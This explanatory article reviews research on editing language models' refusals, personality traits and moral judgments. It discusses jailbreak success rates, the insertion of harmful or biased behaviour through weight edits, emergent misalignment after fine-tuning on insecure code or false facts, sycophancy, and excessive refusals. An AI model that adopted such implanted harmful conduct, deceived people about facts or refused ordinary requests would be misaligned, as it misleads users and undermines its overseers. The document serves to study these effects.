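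Protection against jailbreaks was less consistent. On the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 14.8% to 1.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. EVA's figures for those two models are lower, but they come from different attacks and a different judge, so they don't show which edit is better. The 512 harmless instructions came from a general-purpose dataset, not one such as XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous. High compliance on them suggests that the edited model still answers everyday requests, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a chemistry student asking why a compound explodes.

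## Can a personality trait be edited?

DELMAN and EVA give every edit the same target, a refusal. Personality is harder to specify because an anxious or outgoing person shows the trait in many different remarks. Editing can change how a model sounds when it gives an opinion or replies to someone's news, but a prompt often does this at least as well. None of the editing experiments measured whether the model's decisions changed too.

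Much of this work uses the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions).

### One trait on one topic

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called PersonalityEdit. It covers 2,000 topics, such as the band Coldplay and the French city of Arras, and three traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4 wrote opinions on each topic to express each trait. For Arras, it wrote an extraverted opinion recommending the city's mix of history and culture, and a neurotic one complaining that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness. The researchers asked GPT-4 for narrower facets, such as anxiety or depression for neuroticism, to avoid reducing the traits to praise and complaint.

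Each edit specifies one topic and one trait. If the topic is Coldplay, the edited model should show the trait when asked what it thinks of Coldplay, but its opinions on every other topic should stay the same.

Two of the benchmark's metrics use the probability that the model assigns to opinions GPT-4 has already written. Edit success applies to the edited topic, and drawdown measures unwanted change on other topics. The other three metrics use text that the edited model writes about the edited topic:

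- Accuracy is the share of responses that a classifier assigns to the target trait. The classifier is a small language model trained on GPT-4's opinions.
- TPEI (Target Personality Edit Index) measures how much more strongly the same classifier leans toward the target trait than it did for the original model's response.
- PAE (Personality Adjective Evaluation) is the change in a rating from 1 to 5 that GPT-4 gives for how well the response fits a list of adjectives. The published scores appear to be multiplied by 100.

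The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b-chat. IKE, a form of in-context editing, puts examples in the prompt, while the persona prompt is an instruction.

| | Edit success (higher is better) | Drawdown (lower is better) | Accuracy (%) | TPEI | PAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48.61 | 0.79 | 29.82 | 0.207 | 28.00 |
| SERAC | 51.74 | 0.22 | – | – | – |
| IKE | 45.75 | 14.11 | 72.00 | 3.154 | 77.49 |
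| Persona prompt | 35.33 | 23.83 | 68.50 | 2.721 | 70.69 |

If the edits target the three traits equally often, a model that ignores the edits should be right about a third of the time. MEND's accuracy of 29.82% is therefore no better than chance, even though Mao and colleagues removed its incoherent responses before scoring. SERAC has no scores in the last three columns because it produced no fluent text. IKE reached 72.00%, and its accuracy was no higher with larger models (71.00% with 13 billion parameters and 71.50% with 70 billion).

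### Why do the metrics disagree?

SERAC did best on both metrics that use existing text, although it couldn't write a usable opinion. This can happen because those metrics measure the probability the model assigns to an opinion written by GPT-4, without requiring the model to write anything.

Suppose an edit raises the probability of each token in a 40-token opinion from 20% to 30%, given the tokens before it. The whole opinion becomes about 11 million times more likely. But the model will still usually pick a different token, and from then on it has to continue its own text instead of GPT-4's. The edit may have made the model worse at continuing its own text without affecting the score. Mao and colleagues conclude that edit success and drawdown are unreliable for this task.

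Metrics based on the model's own text can conflict too. In GPT-J, the persona prompt had a TPEI of 2.791, slightly higher than in Llama-2-7b-chat. But accuracy was only 34.50%, about chance, and GPT-4 rated the responses as slightly less fitting than the original ones. TPEI averages changes in log probability, so a few responses that the classifier originally gave a very low probability of showing the trait can raise the average a lot.

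It is also unclear how well any of these methods confines the trait to one topic. Drawdown is high for both prompting methods, presumably because the persona prompt stays in place when the model is asked about other topics. A user could remove the prompt. Accuracy, TPEI and PAE cover only the edited topic, so nobody checked whether a model edited to sound anxious about Coldplay also sounds anxious about Arras.

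A more basic problem is that the benchmark edits opinions on single topics, while psychologists use the Big Five to describe tendencies that appear across many situations. We wouldn't call someone neurotic for worrying only about Coldplay. As Mao and colleagues partly acknowledge, a successful edit on this benchmark is closer to SERAC's earlier experiment with sentiment about bananas than to a change in personality. If an edit did change a general trait, it would affect opinions on every topic, and the benchmark would count this as damage.

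### At which layers can a probe detect the trait?

In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark to look for representations of personality in 11 open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. They told each model to answer questions as if it had one of the three traits, recorded its internal state at every layer, and trained a linear probe for each layer to identify the trait from that state.

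They scored the probes by how much the state reduces uncertainty about the trait:

$$I(R_\ell \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R_\ell)$$

Here $Y$ is the trait, $R_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, and $H$ is the best linear classifier's remaining uncertainty about the trait, without the state in the first term and with it in the second. For three equally common traits, the measure's maximum is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The paper defines the measure with base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum 1.58, but the published scores level off almost exactly at 1.10.

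In LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, the score averaged 0.42 in the first four layers, 0.88 in the next four, 1.04 in the four after that and 1.10 in the rest. So from about the middle of the network onward, the probe could identify the trait almost perfectly. The version without instruction tuning showed nearly the same pattern, ending at 1.09.

These probes may be detecting the instruction rather than a personality. Every prompt named the trait the model should adopt, and a probe could probably also detect a color or city named in a prompt. GPT-J's results support this interpretation. Its last layers scored 1.07, close to the maximum, even though Mao and colleagues found that GPT-J hardly expressed the requested trait in its answers. The prompts in the two papers may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a model's hidden state can contain information about the instruction even when the model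 doesn't follow it.

### Can the edit override a persona prompt?

Ju and colleagues then used the probes to change the model's responses. Their method doesn't edit weights. Each time the model generates a token, it checks every layer's state with the probe, and if the probe doesn't detect the target trait, it shifts the state by

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat p) - b - w^T R}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

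$R$ is the current state, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias for the target trait, and $\hat p$ is the probability the probe should assign to that trait. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ converts $\hat p$ to a score on the probe's scale. The first fraction gives the length of the shift and the second gives its direction, so the state moves just far enough for the probe to assign $\hat p$.

For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $R = (1, -1)$, the probe's score for the state is $3 - 4 = -1$. A probability of $\hat p = 0.9$ requires a score of about 2.2. Since $w$ has length 5, the state has to move by $3.2/5 = 0.64$ along $(0.6, 0.8)$, to about $(1.38, -0.49)$.

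The researchers tested the method by prompting for one trait while editing for another. In the LLaMA 3.1 8B base model, it succeeded 44.33% of the time on average over the six possible conversions, compared with 32.66% for IKE and 30.28% for MEND. A model that simply followed the prompt should score close to zero, well below all three results.

MEND's average success rate is misleading because, in LLaMA 2 7B Chat, it succeeded more than 93% of the time when the target was extraversion and never when it was another trait. The classifier apparently labeled nearly everything the edited model wrote as extraverted. GPT-4's ratings for the target traits fell slightly on average, so the apparent successes didn't reflect a real shift to the target trait.

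The probe-based method also worked much better in one direction than the other. It turned agreeable responses into neurotic ones 45.21% of the time in LLaMA 2 7B Chat and 48.57% in the LLaMA 3.1 base model, but turned neurotic responses into agreeable ones only 1.67% and 3.13% of the time. IKE did better at this second conversion. Ju and colleagues suggest that the two traits are hard to convert because their states are far apart in the middle layers. But the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why one conversion succeeded so much more often.

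Neuroticism may be easier to exaggerate. In one published example, the prompt asks for an extraverted opinion of Murano, the Venetian island known for its glass, and the edit is meant to produce a neurotic one. The edited model's response includes stage directions for sighing, gulping and shuddering, and repeats the word "gaudy" several times in a row. A classifier should easily recognize this as neurotic, but it reads more like a parody of an anxious person than an anxious person's opinion.

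The method reduces general knowledge only slightly. LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.75% on MMLU before the edit and between 63.15% and 63.54% afterward, while MEND reduced the score to about 59%. But responses took about three times as long to generate. And because the method doesn't change the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

### Editing answers to a personality questionnaire

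Hwang and colleagues' method, PALETTE, does change the weights. It uses r-ROME, the ROME variant mentioned earlier, to edit what a model says about itself.

The researchers based their edits on a test for the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people by four pairs of opposites: extraversion and introversion, intuition and sensing, thinking and feeling, and judging and perceiving. For each trait, they rewrote test items as questions with two options, followed by the start of an answer. They then edited the model so its next word matched the trait. By default, they made 12 edits, all in layer 15 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The subject of an edit is usually "I", but some of the published examples use "me", and one uses "facts".

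Some target words have little to do with personality by themselves, and only the question connects them to a trait. One extraversion edit targets "taking", from "taking the lead" at social gatherings, and one sensing edit targets "staying", from "staying within familiar territory".

In the test, the edited model replies to people describing everyday experiences, such as a good day at work, rather than repeating the questionnaire. For each reply, GPT-4o splits 100% between the two opposing traits. A Thinking score of 0.62 means GPT-4o rated the replies 62% Thinking and 38% Feeling on average, not that 62% of replies showed logical thinking.

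Each cell below gives the score for the original model, PALETTE, a persona prompt, and PALETTE with the prompt.

| Target trait | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.410 / 0.524 / 0.716 / 0.728 | 0.476 / 0.485 / 0.699 / 0.711 |
| Introversion | 0.560 / 0.636 / 0.560 / 0.685 | 0.524 / 0.585 / 0.589 / 0.678 |
| Intuition | 0.420 / 0.521 / 0.756 / 0.805 | 0.245 / 0.403 / 0.823 / 0.826 |
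| Sensing | 0.580 / 0.685 / 0.630 / 0.728 | 0.755 / 0.780 / 0.794 / 0.805 |
| Thinking | 0.365 / 0.620 / 0.305 / 0.665 | 0.381 / 0.444 / 0.585 / 0.591 |
| Feeling | 0.635 / 0.726 / 0.723 / 0.778 | 0.619 / 0.664 / 0.786 / 0.791 |
| Judging | 0.508 / 0.634 / 0.549 / 0.648 | 0.506 / 0.545 / 0.780 / 0.782 |
| Perceiving | 0.492 / 0.547 / 0.578 / 0.623 | 0.494 / 0.529 / 0.711 / 0.845 |

The Thinking result in Qwen is the strongest evidence for PALETTE. The edit raised the score from 0.365 to 0.620, while prompting the model to be logical and objective lowered it to 0.305. Putting the same 12 questions and answers in the prompt as examples raised it only to 0.430, so the edit did more than provide examples. Fine-tuning on more than 10,000 labeled examples reached 0.610, about the same as PALETTE.

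This result doesn't carry over to the larger model. In Mistral, PALETTE raised the Thinking score from 0.381 to 0.444, while the prompt alone raised it to 0.585. The prompt beat PALETTE on all eight traits in Mistral, with an average gain of 0.22 over the original model, compared with 0.05 for PALETTE. In Qwen, the average gains were about equal (0.11 and 0.12). The most likely reason is that a model as small as Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters, doesn't follow persona prompts reliably, which leaves more room for the edit to help.

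PALETTE might still be useful if it made a trait harder to override. Hwang and colleagues tested this by prompting the edited model for the opposite trait, and defined robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{|p - 0.5|}$$

where $p$ is the personality score under the opposing prompt. This formula rewards neutral replies, not persistence of the trait. Suppose we edit a model toward Thinking and then prompt it for Feeling. If its Thinking score stays at 0.7, robustness is 5. If the score drops to 0.45, robustness is 20, even though the edit has lost its effect. In a separate comparison of replies under opposing prompts, the edited model showed the opposing trait better than the original model in no more than half of the pairs. This is better evidence of resistance, but it doesn't show how much of the intended trait survives.

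Qwen showed little damage in the quality checks. For seven of the eight edits, naturalness stayed between 3.99 and 4.14 out of 5, compared with 4.08 originally. It fell to 3.64 after the Perceiving edit, which also reduced the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 0.14 to 0.10. The researchers report the same drop in Mistral and attribute it to a mismatch between open-ended language and the structured style of most models. But the Mistral table repeats all 27 numbers from the Qwen table, so it is probably a copying error and doesn't support this explanation.

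### Which "I" does the edit affect?

Hwang and colleagues say that PALETTE changes the model's "internal self-representations", but the method doesn't restrict the edit to uses of "I" that refer to the model. In a chatbot's input, "I" usually refers to the user.

In the published example, the user's message begins "I had a good day at work", but the replies from the original model, the Thinking edit and the Feeling edit don't contain the word "I". If the edit works through "I" in this case, it must alter the state of the user's "I", which then influences the reply through attention. The edit may instead spread to other words. Either way, the example doesn't show a changed self-concept. A simple test of whether the edit depends on "I" would be to give the edited model messages without first-person pronouns and see whether the personality scores still change.

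The settings may have made it easier for the edit to spread. The paper's formula includes the covariance matrix $C$, which ROME uses to limit disturbance to ordinary text, but the published settings for Qwen switch this adjustment off. Without it, the edit could affect any key that overlaps with "I", however common that key is.

Repeated edits can also add up. Suppose the keys at any two occurrences of "I" overlap by 0.2, and every edit pushes toward the same value. The first edit moves all other occurrences 20% of the way to that value, and each later edit covers 20% of the remaining distance. After $n$ edits, an unedited occurrence has moved $1 - 0.8^n$ of the way, which is 59% after four edits, 83% after eight and 93% after 12. A dozen edits can therefore influence a lot of first-person text even when the overlap is small.

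In practice the target words differ, so only what their values have in common would accumulate this way. The Thinking scores in Qwen follow a similar curve, at 0.515 after four edits, 0.594 after eight and 0.620 after 12. But Extraversion made nearly all of its gain in the first four edits and lost about 43% of that gain with 16, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

It is also hard to tell from the example what the edit changed. The model edited toward Thinking opens with "You have an interesting perspective" in reply to someone watching television after work. This is less warm than the original reply, "You're doing great!", but not noticeably more logical. In the MBTI, Thinking describes how people make decisions, but the test doesn't ask the model to make any. We could ask the edited model to choose between an efficient plan and one that spares someone's feelings, then check whether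 its choice changes, not just its wording.

### Do self-descriptions predict behavior?

PALETTE assumes that changing a model's answers about itself will also change how it acts. Several recent papers give reason to doubt this, although they don't test PALETTE.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and then tested their behavior. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many cards to turn over, weighing rewards against penalties. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user's opinion, by having the model answer a moral dilemma and then see a user disagree. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B did clearly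 better than chance, so the gap between questionnaire answers and behavior may be smaller in some large models.

Prompts describing an agreeable or self-controlled character strongly changed the models' questionnaire answers, but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy and risk-taking. A persona prompt can therefore change how a model describes itself without changing its behavior to match.

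Broad traits predict specific actions only weakly in humans too, so the questionnaire could be the problem. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in 11 models by comparing Big Five questions, such as whether the model is cautious, with questions about its intentions in the task, such as whether it plans to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers about intentions predicted risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty with an average correlation of 0.40, similar to that in humans. Big Five answers had no reliable relationship with these behaviors.

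Much of this relationship depended on the model seeing its earlier answers. When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation overall. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more stable between conversations but didn't restore the relationship in any of the other nine.

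Questionnaires written for humans may also miss the ways language models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too often and adding unnecessary disclaimers. People then rated samples of the models' writing for the same traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was only 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but even this was uncertain with 25 models. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, although the raters agreed with each other more about this trait than about any other.

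*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched its behavioral test to the questionnaire even more closely, by building each scenario from a questionnaire statement the model had rated. Across 25 models, self-descriptions still predicted behavior poorly.

These papers mostly compare different models or change their prompts, whereas an edit changes the weights. In principle, an edit could affect something inside the model that influences both its self-descriptions and its behavior. But *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and DPO, which also change the weights, worked well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but less well when models responded to situations or when a classifier judged their writing style.

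The best evidence that self-descriptions are connected to behavior comes from experiments that train a behavior first. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked, these models described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a single rank-one adapter, a very small trained addition to the weights, was enough to produce this kind of self-description. The effect was specific to each area of behavior and didn't amount to general self-knowledge.

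PALETTE works in the opposite direction, editing a model's self-descriptions to change its behavior. A model trained to take risks may learn to call itself risk-seeking, but editing that self-description won't necessarily make a model take more risks. In PALETTE's test conversations, such edits can affect the tone of unrelated replies. The results of Han and colleagues suggest that choices are harder to change than tone.

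Contreras also gives a reason to be careful with model judges. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Hwang and colleagues asked people to compare replies from Qwen, and the people's preferences mostly agreed with the automated judge's. They report no such check for Mistral.

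### Is a persona vector a better fit?

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers find it by averaging the activations for responses that show the trait and subtracting the average for responses that don't. As in activation steering toward refusal, they can strengthen the trait by adding the vector while the model runs, or weaken it by subtracting the vector. They can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the vector.

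In principle, adding a persona vector suits personality better than ROME does. ROME's edit depends on a key, so its effect varies with the words in the conversation, whereas a persona vector adds the same push everywhere, without being tied to "I" or any other word. That constant push was a drawback for refusal, where the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but a trait is supposed to appear across situations.

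The size of the effect varies by trait and model. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) steered four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters up and down on each of the Big Five traits. The difference in trait scores between the two directions ranged from 1.0 point for neuroticism in Ministral-8B to 3.5 for extraversion in Ministral-24B. Steering a trait downward usually reduced fluency, by as much as 1.6 points for openness in Ministral-8B.

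Prompts can still override this kind of steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering reliably changed which self-descriptions a model chose, but a character description in the prompt dominated the steering. Ju and colleagues' method sometimes overcame such a prompt, perhaps because it corrects the state at every layer and token until the probe detects the target trait.

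Simple styles and traits seem easier to steer than whole characters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that in LLaMA-2-70B, steering worked well for specific style cues and simple traits such as power-seeking, but less well for giving the model a complete identity. PersonalityEdit and PALETTE mostly measure style, so their positive results may not extend to keeping a character consistent through a long conversation.

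However, changing internal features can affect more than style. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) intervened on features related to personality and tested the model on SocialEval, which uses social scripts to measure abilities such as teamwork and emotional regulation. Strengthening conscientiousness improved the model's scores for responsibility, ethical competence and teamwork, which fits findings about conscientious people. These scores still come from responses to written scenarios, but they come closer to measuring a trait than a friendly reply or an opinion about Coldplay does. Running the same scripts on a model edited with PALETTE would show whether PALETTE's 12 edits change more than tone.

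## Does editing one moral judgment change others?

PALETTE's test conversations mostly measure tone, whereas a moral dilemma requires the model to make a choice. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited models' responses to such dilemmas and report that a single edit can change a model's answers to many other moral questions. They call this a shift in the model's "global moral alignment". Their tests don't show whether the edit changed something like a moral outlook, taught the model to favor one answer, or damaged the model.

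### What BehaviorBench measures

BehaviorBench, the benchmark they built for this work, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, in three tiers:

- Tier 1 has 100 everyday situations from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of social norms. It tests whether a model notices that something is morally relevant.
- Tier 2 has 800 scenarios, most with a fairly clear answer. Five sets from the ETHICS dataset cover justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules) and commonsense morality, which has an ordinary and a harder set. Two sets come from Jiminy Cricket, a collection of text-based games, and one contains low-ambiguity dilemmas from a dataset called MoralChoice.
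- Tier 3 has 101 high-ambiguity dilemmas from MoralChoice.

Moral accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the benchmark's labels. Unedited models' scores fall from Tier 1 to Tier 3, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the growing complexity of the scenarios. But some Tier 3 labels are open to dispute, so a model can lose accuracy in this tier without becoming less ethical. In one dilemma, the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's suffering. The benchmark counts refusing as the good action, but many thoughtful people would disagree.

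### Actions and judgments as facts

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Huang and colleagues fit moral questions into this form in two ways. An action edit changes what the model says it would do in a given scenario, while a judgment edit changes how it evaluates a given action. The action edit below uses a scenario from the benchmark, and the judgment edit adapts it for comparison.

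| | Subject | Relation | Old object | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | the Space Needle | location | Seattle | Paris |
| Action edit | discussing group project contributions | what the model would do | exaggerate its own part | give its teammates credit |
| Judgment edit | exaggerating one's part in a group project | moral evaluation | acceptable | wrong |

Only MoralChoice gives the model distinct actions to choose from, so the researchers used its 201 scenarios for action edits and the 800 scenarios from other datasets for judgment edits.

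GPT-4.1 condensed each MoralChoice scenario into a short phrase and wrote an open question containing that exact phrase, such as "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" This gives ROME a phrase to use as its subject. ROME computes its key from the phrase's last token, which here is part of "contributions". The key can reflect the whole phrase, but nothing in the method makes it represent honesty in particular, and it might mostly represent teamwork.

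*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) uses nearly the same format for more than 1,200 moral judgments, tested mainly on GPT-2 XL. One edit changes what "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". For ROME, Ripa and Davies also take the key from the last token of the action, and they edit a default layer without running causal tracing. Each record includes prompts about neighboring judgments that the edit should leave unchanged, so *CounterMoral* would count a broad moral shift as a side effect. Huang and colleagues instead present such a shift as a capability with both benefits and risks.

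### Do the edits work on their own scenarios?

Huang and colleagues tested 9 open models and 20 proprietary ones, but they show results for weight edits on only five, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The weight-editing methods were ROME and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning restricted to selected layers. The other four open models and all the proprietary ones received only in-context editing, without any examples in the prompt.

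On the five small models, ROME and FT-M produced the intended answer to the edited scenario more reliably than in-context editing did, whether the edit was toward benevolent or harmful conduct. The paper shows these efficacy scores in bar charts without printed values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps. On MoralChoice, MEMIT and LoRA were about as effective.

On the proprietary models, in-context edits toward good conduct worked much better than edits toward harmful conduct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3 resisted harmful edits better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not describe current ones. An in-context edit is an instruction that the model can decline to follow, so this test resembles a simple jailbreak and measures a different kind of vulnerability from the one ROME exploits. Part of the gap between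 good and harmful edits may arise because a model that already behaves well in a scenario gives the intended answer even if the prompt has no effect.

An editor with high efficacy on one scenario may still be unable to install a consistent way of judging. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used model editing to try to give a model an expert's evaluation behavior. The edits made small, useful changes but often worked poorly when the expert's behavior was far from the original model's. Much of the difference from BehaviorBench's results is probably due to the targets, since BehaviorBench requires one chosen answer to one question, while an expert's judgment is a pattern across many cases.

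### How far does a single edit reach?

Huang and colleagues measured the model's moral accuracy on other scenarios before and after a single edit. They report extensive shifts in all three tiers. ROME and FT-M generally had larger effects than in-context editing, while action edits and judgment edits had similar effects.

However, the paper's main charts of these broad shifts cover only harmful edits, and damage to the model could also make its answers worse. Damage would be a poor explanation if one benevolent edit also improved answers across many unrelated dilemmas. Huang and colleagues show that benevolent edits change the answers they target, but this doesn't establish whether those edits improve other answers too.

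The broad shift also conflicts with the paper's definition of a successful edit, which requires every answer outside the edited set to stay the same. By that standard, a change across hundreds of other scenarios is over-editing, like the refusals of harmless requests that followed some safety edits.

Some of the same researchers had earlier found a similar effect with social bias. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, as summarized on the project page for *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, they used ROME to insert one biased sentence about gender into Llama3-8B. This raised the model's bias scores for gender and for most other types of bias, including race and religion. ROME and fine-tuning raised general bias much more than in-context editing did.

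Edits can unintentionally affect a model's bias. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues tested weight edits on five language models and found that the edited models showed more bias toward certain demographic groups. So a change in a model's social or moral answers after an edit isn't enough to show that the edit's moral content caused it.

### Three explanations for a broad shift

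Many moral judgments may depend on a shared representation in the model, such as a direction that separates right from wrong. An edit that changes how the model uses this representation would affect every judgment that depends on it. The phrase "global moral alignment" suggests this explanation.

The edit may instead make the model favor a particular answer, such as "acceptable", "no" or option A. This is plausible with ROME because its update moves the output for every overlapping key along the same line. If the new value makes "no" more likely for one scenario, it will also do so for other scenarios with similar keys.

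For example, suppose the model answers "yes" to "Is this wrong?" when its internal score for an action is positive, and "no" when the score is negative. A dishonest action scores 1 and a harmless one scores −1. An edit lowers the score of a different dishonest action by 3, and its key overlaps both of the others by 0.5. If the effect is proportional to the overlap, both scores fall by 1.5. The first dishonest action now scores −0.5, so the model no longer calls it wrong. The harmless action scores −2.5, so the model still answers correctly. If this happened throughout a test with equal numbers of wrong and harmless actions, accuracy would drop from 100% to 50% only because the edit made the model answer "no" every time.

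The third possibility is that the edit damaged the model generally. A model that has become worse at reading scenarios or following instructions will also give more wrong answers about morality. With two possible answers, serious damage pushes accuracy toward 50%, just as always giving the same answer does. Accuracy well below 50% would be harder to explain by either, because the model would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to choose the wrong one so consistently.

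Reversing the question would help distinguish the three explanations. Suppose an edit changes the answer to "Is it wrong to exaggerate your part in a group project?" from "yes" to "no". The table shows what each explanation predicts for other questions.

| Question after the edit | Shared moral representation | Bias toward "no" | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this wrong?", about other wrong actions | More "no" | More "no" | More errors |
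| "Is this acceptable?", about the same actions | More "yes" | More "no" | More errors |
| Yes-or-no questions about facts | Little change | More "no" | More errors |

The first row, which is the closest of the three to what moral accuracy measures, can't distinguish a moral change from an answer bias. The second row can, because a model that has become more permissive should change its answer when the question is reversed, while a model that prefers "no" should keep saying it.

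A control edit with no moral content would be just as useful. A researcher could use the same editor to change the answer to "Is the Space Needle in Seattle?" from "yes" to "no", with a weight change of the same size. If this edit lowered moral accuracy as much as the group project edit did, the moral content of the group project edit would not be responsible for the drop.

Measuring key overlap between scenarios could show how editing one moral judgment affects others. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that ROME edits in later layers of GPT-J carried over to reworded questions less often. In those layers, the keys for the original and reworded questions were less similar. If moral edits spread in the same way, the largest changes should appear in scenarios whose keys are closest to the edited one. Researchers could then check whether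 those scenarios share a moral principle or only similar wording.

### What the side-effect tests rule out

Huang and colleagues did run useful controls. They balanced the labels in their datasets, repeated the tests of broad shifts five times, and checked whether the edits affected general knowledge and reasoning in Llama3-8B. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the edited models' scores averaged over five edits. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, NaturalQuestions has factual questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. NLI (natural language inference) tests whether one statement follows from another.

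| | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.20 | 33.00 | 99.60 | 85.20 |
| ROME, harmful edit | 61.76 | 33.52 | 99.56 | 84.56 |
| ROME, benevolent edit | 61.00 | 33.12 | 99.44 | 84.48 |
| FT-M, harmful edit | 61.16 | 33.20 | 99.60 | 85.12 |
| FT-M, benevolent edit | 61.36 | 32.68 | 99.60 | 85.08 |

No score fell by more than 1.2 points, which is decent evidence against severe general damage in this model. The result is also consistent with *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), which studied repeated ROME edits and linked the loss of general ability to noise they add to the weights. Such noise has less chance to accumulate with a single edit.

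Two of the tests are probably not very sensitive, though. A GSM8K score of 99.60% is implausibly high for a model of this size, especially one prompted to give the number without any working. On BoolQ, about 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "True" would score about as well as the unedited Llama3-8B did.

The NLI result is more useful because it is also evidence about answer bias. The model had to answer "True" or "False", and it needed to use both words correctly to score 85%. A strong new preference for either word would probably have lowered that score, so the edits don't seem to have made Llama3-8B favor either word everywhere. They could still have made it favor one answer to moral questions, because the keys for those questions probably overlap the edited key more than the keys for NLI questions do.

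Open-ended questions prevent a preference for option A or B from affecting the results, since the model has to describe an action in its own words. Huang and colleagues used them to measure broad shifts in the proprietary models, which received only in-context edits. The MoralChoice questions in their chart of broad shifts after weight edits aren't labeled as open-ended. They also don't report separate accuracies for good and bad actions, results for reversed questions, or the effect of a matched edit without moral content.

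CounterMoral's answers are specific words rather than "right" or "wrong", which could help distinguish a change in moral judgment from a repeated word. After editing the model's answer for what "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates to "self-incrimination", a researcher could ask what apologizing to a friend demonstrates. If the model output "self-incrimination" again, the edit would have spread the word itself. A different unfavorable description, such as "weakness", would be better evidence of a change in how the model judges honesty.

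Answer bias explains the current evidence at least as well as a shared moral representation does, and it requires fewer assumptions about how the model stores morality. The side-effect tests make general damage a less likely explanation for Llama3-8B, but Huang and colleagues don't report these tests for the other four models.

### Is this emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original example, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

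BehaviorBench's broad shifts look similar to those from fine-tuning, but the edited and tested behaviors are more closely related. Huang and colleagues change one answer about morality and test others, often in the same format, whereas insecure code and medical advice have little in common. Fine-tuning also uses a whole dataset, which gives the model much more evidence about how it should behave than one edit does.

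*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether updating a fact can cause emergent misalignment. The researchers chose 12 facts from recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true version. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on three separate datasets. The first taught the true version, the second taught a false version with instructions to assert it and never admit that it was false, and the third taught the same false version as part of a coherent alternative world. None of the datasets contained openly harmful content, and the researchers removed the instructions before training.

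Training on true facts did not change how often models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but training them to assert falsehoods did. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then used a probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the true fact. Among models trained on the "assert it" datasets, those that represented it more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent-world version caused less misalignment. The researchers suggest that misalignment comes from the inconsistency between a model's output and what it still represents as true.

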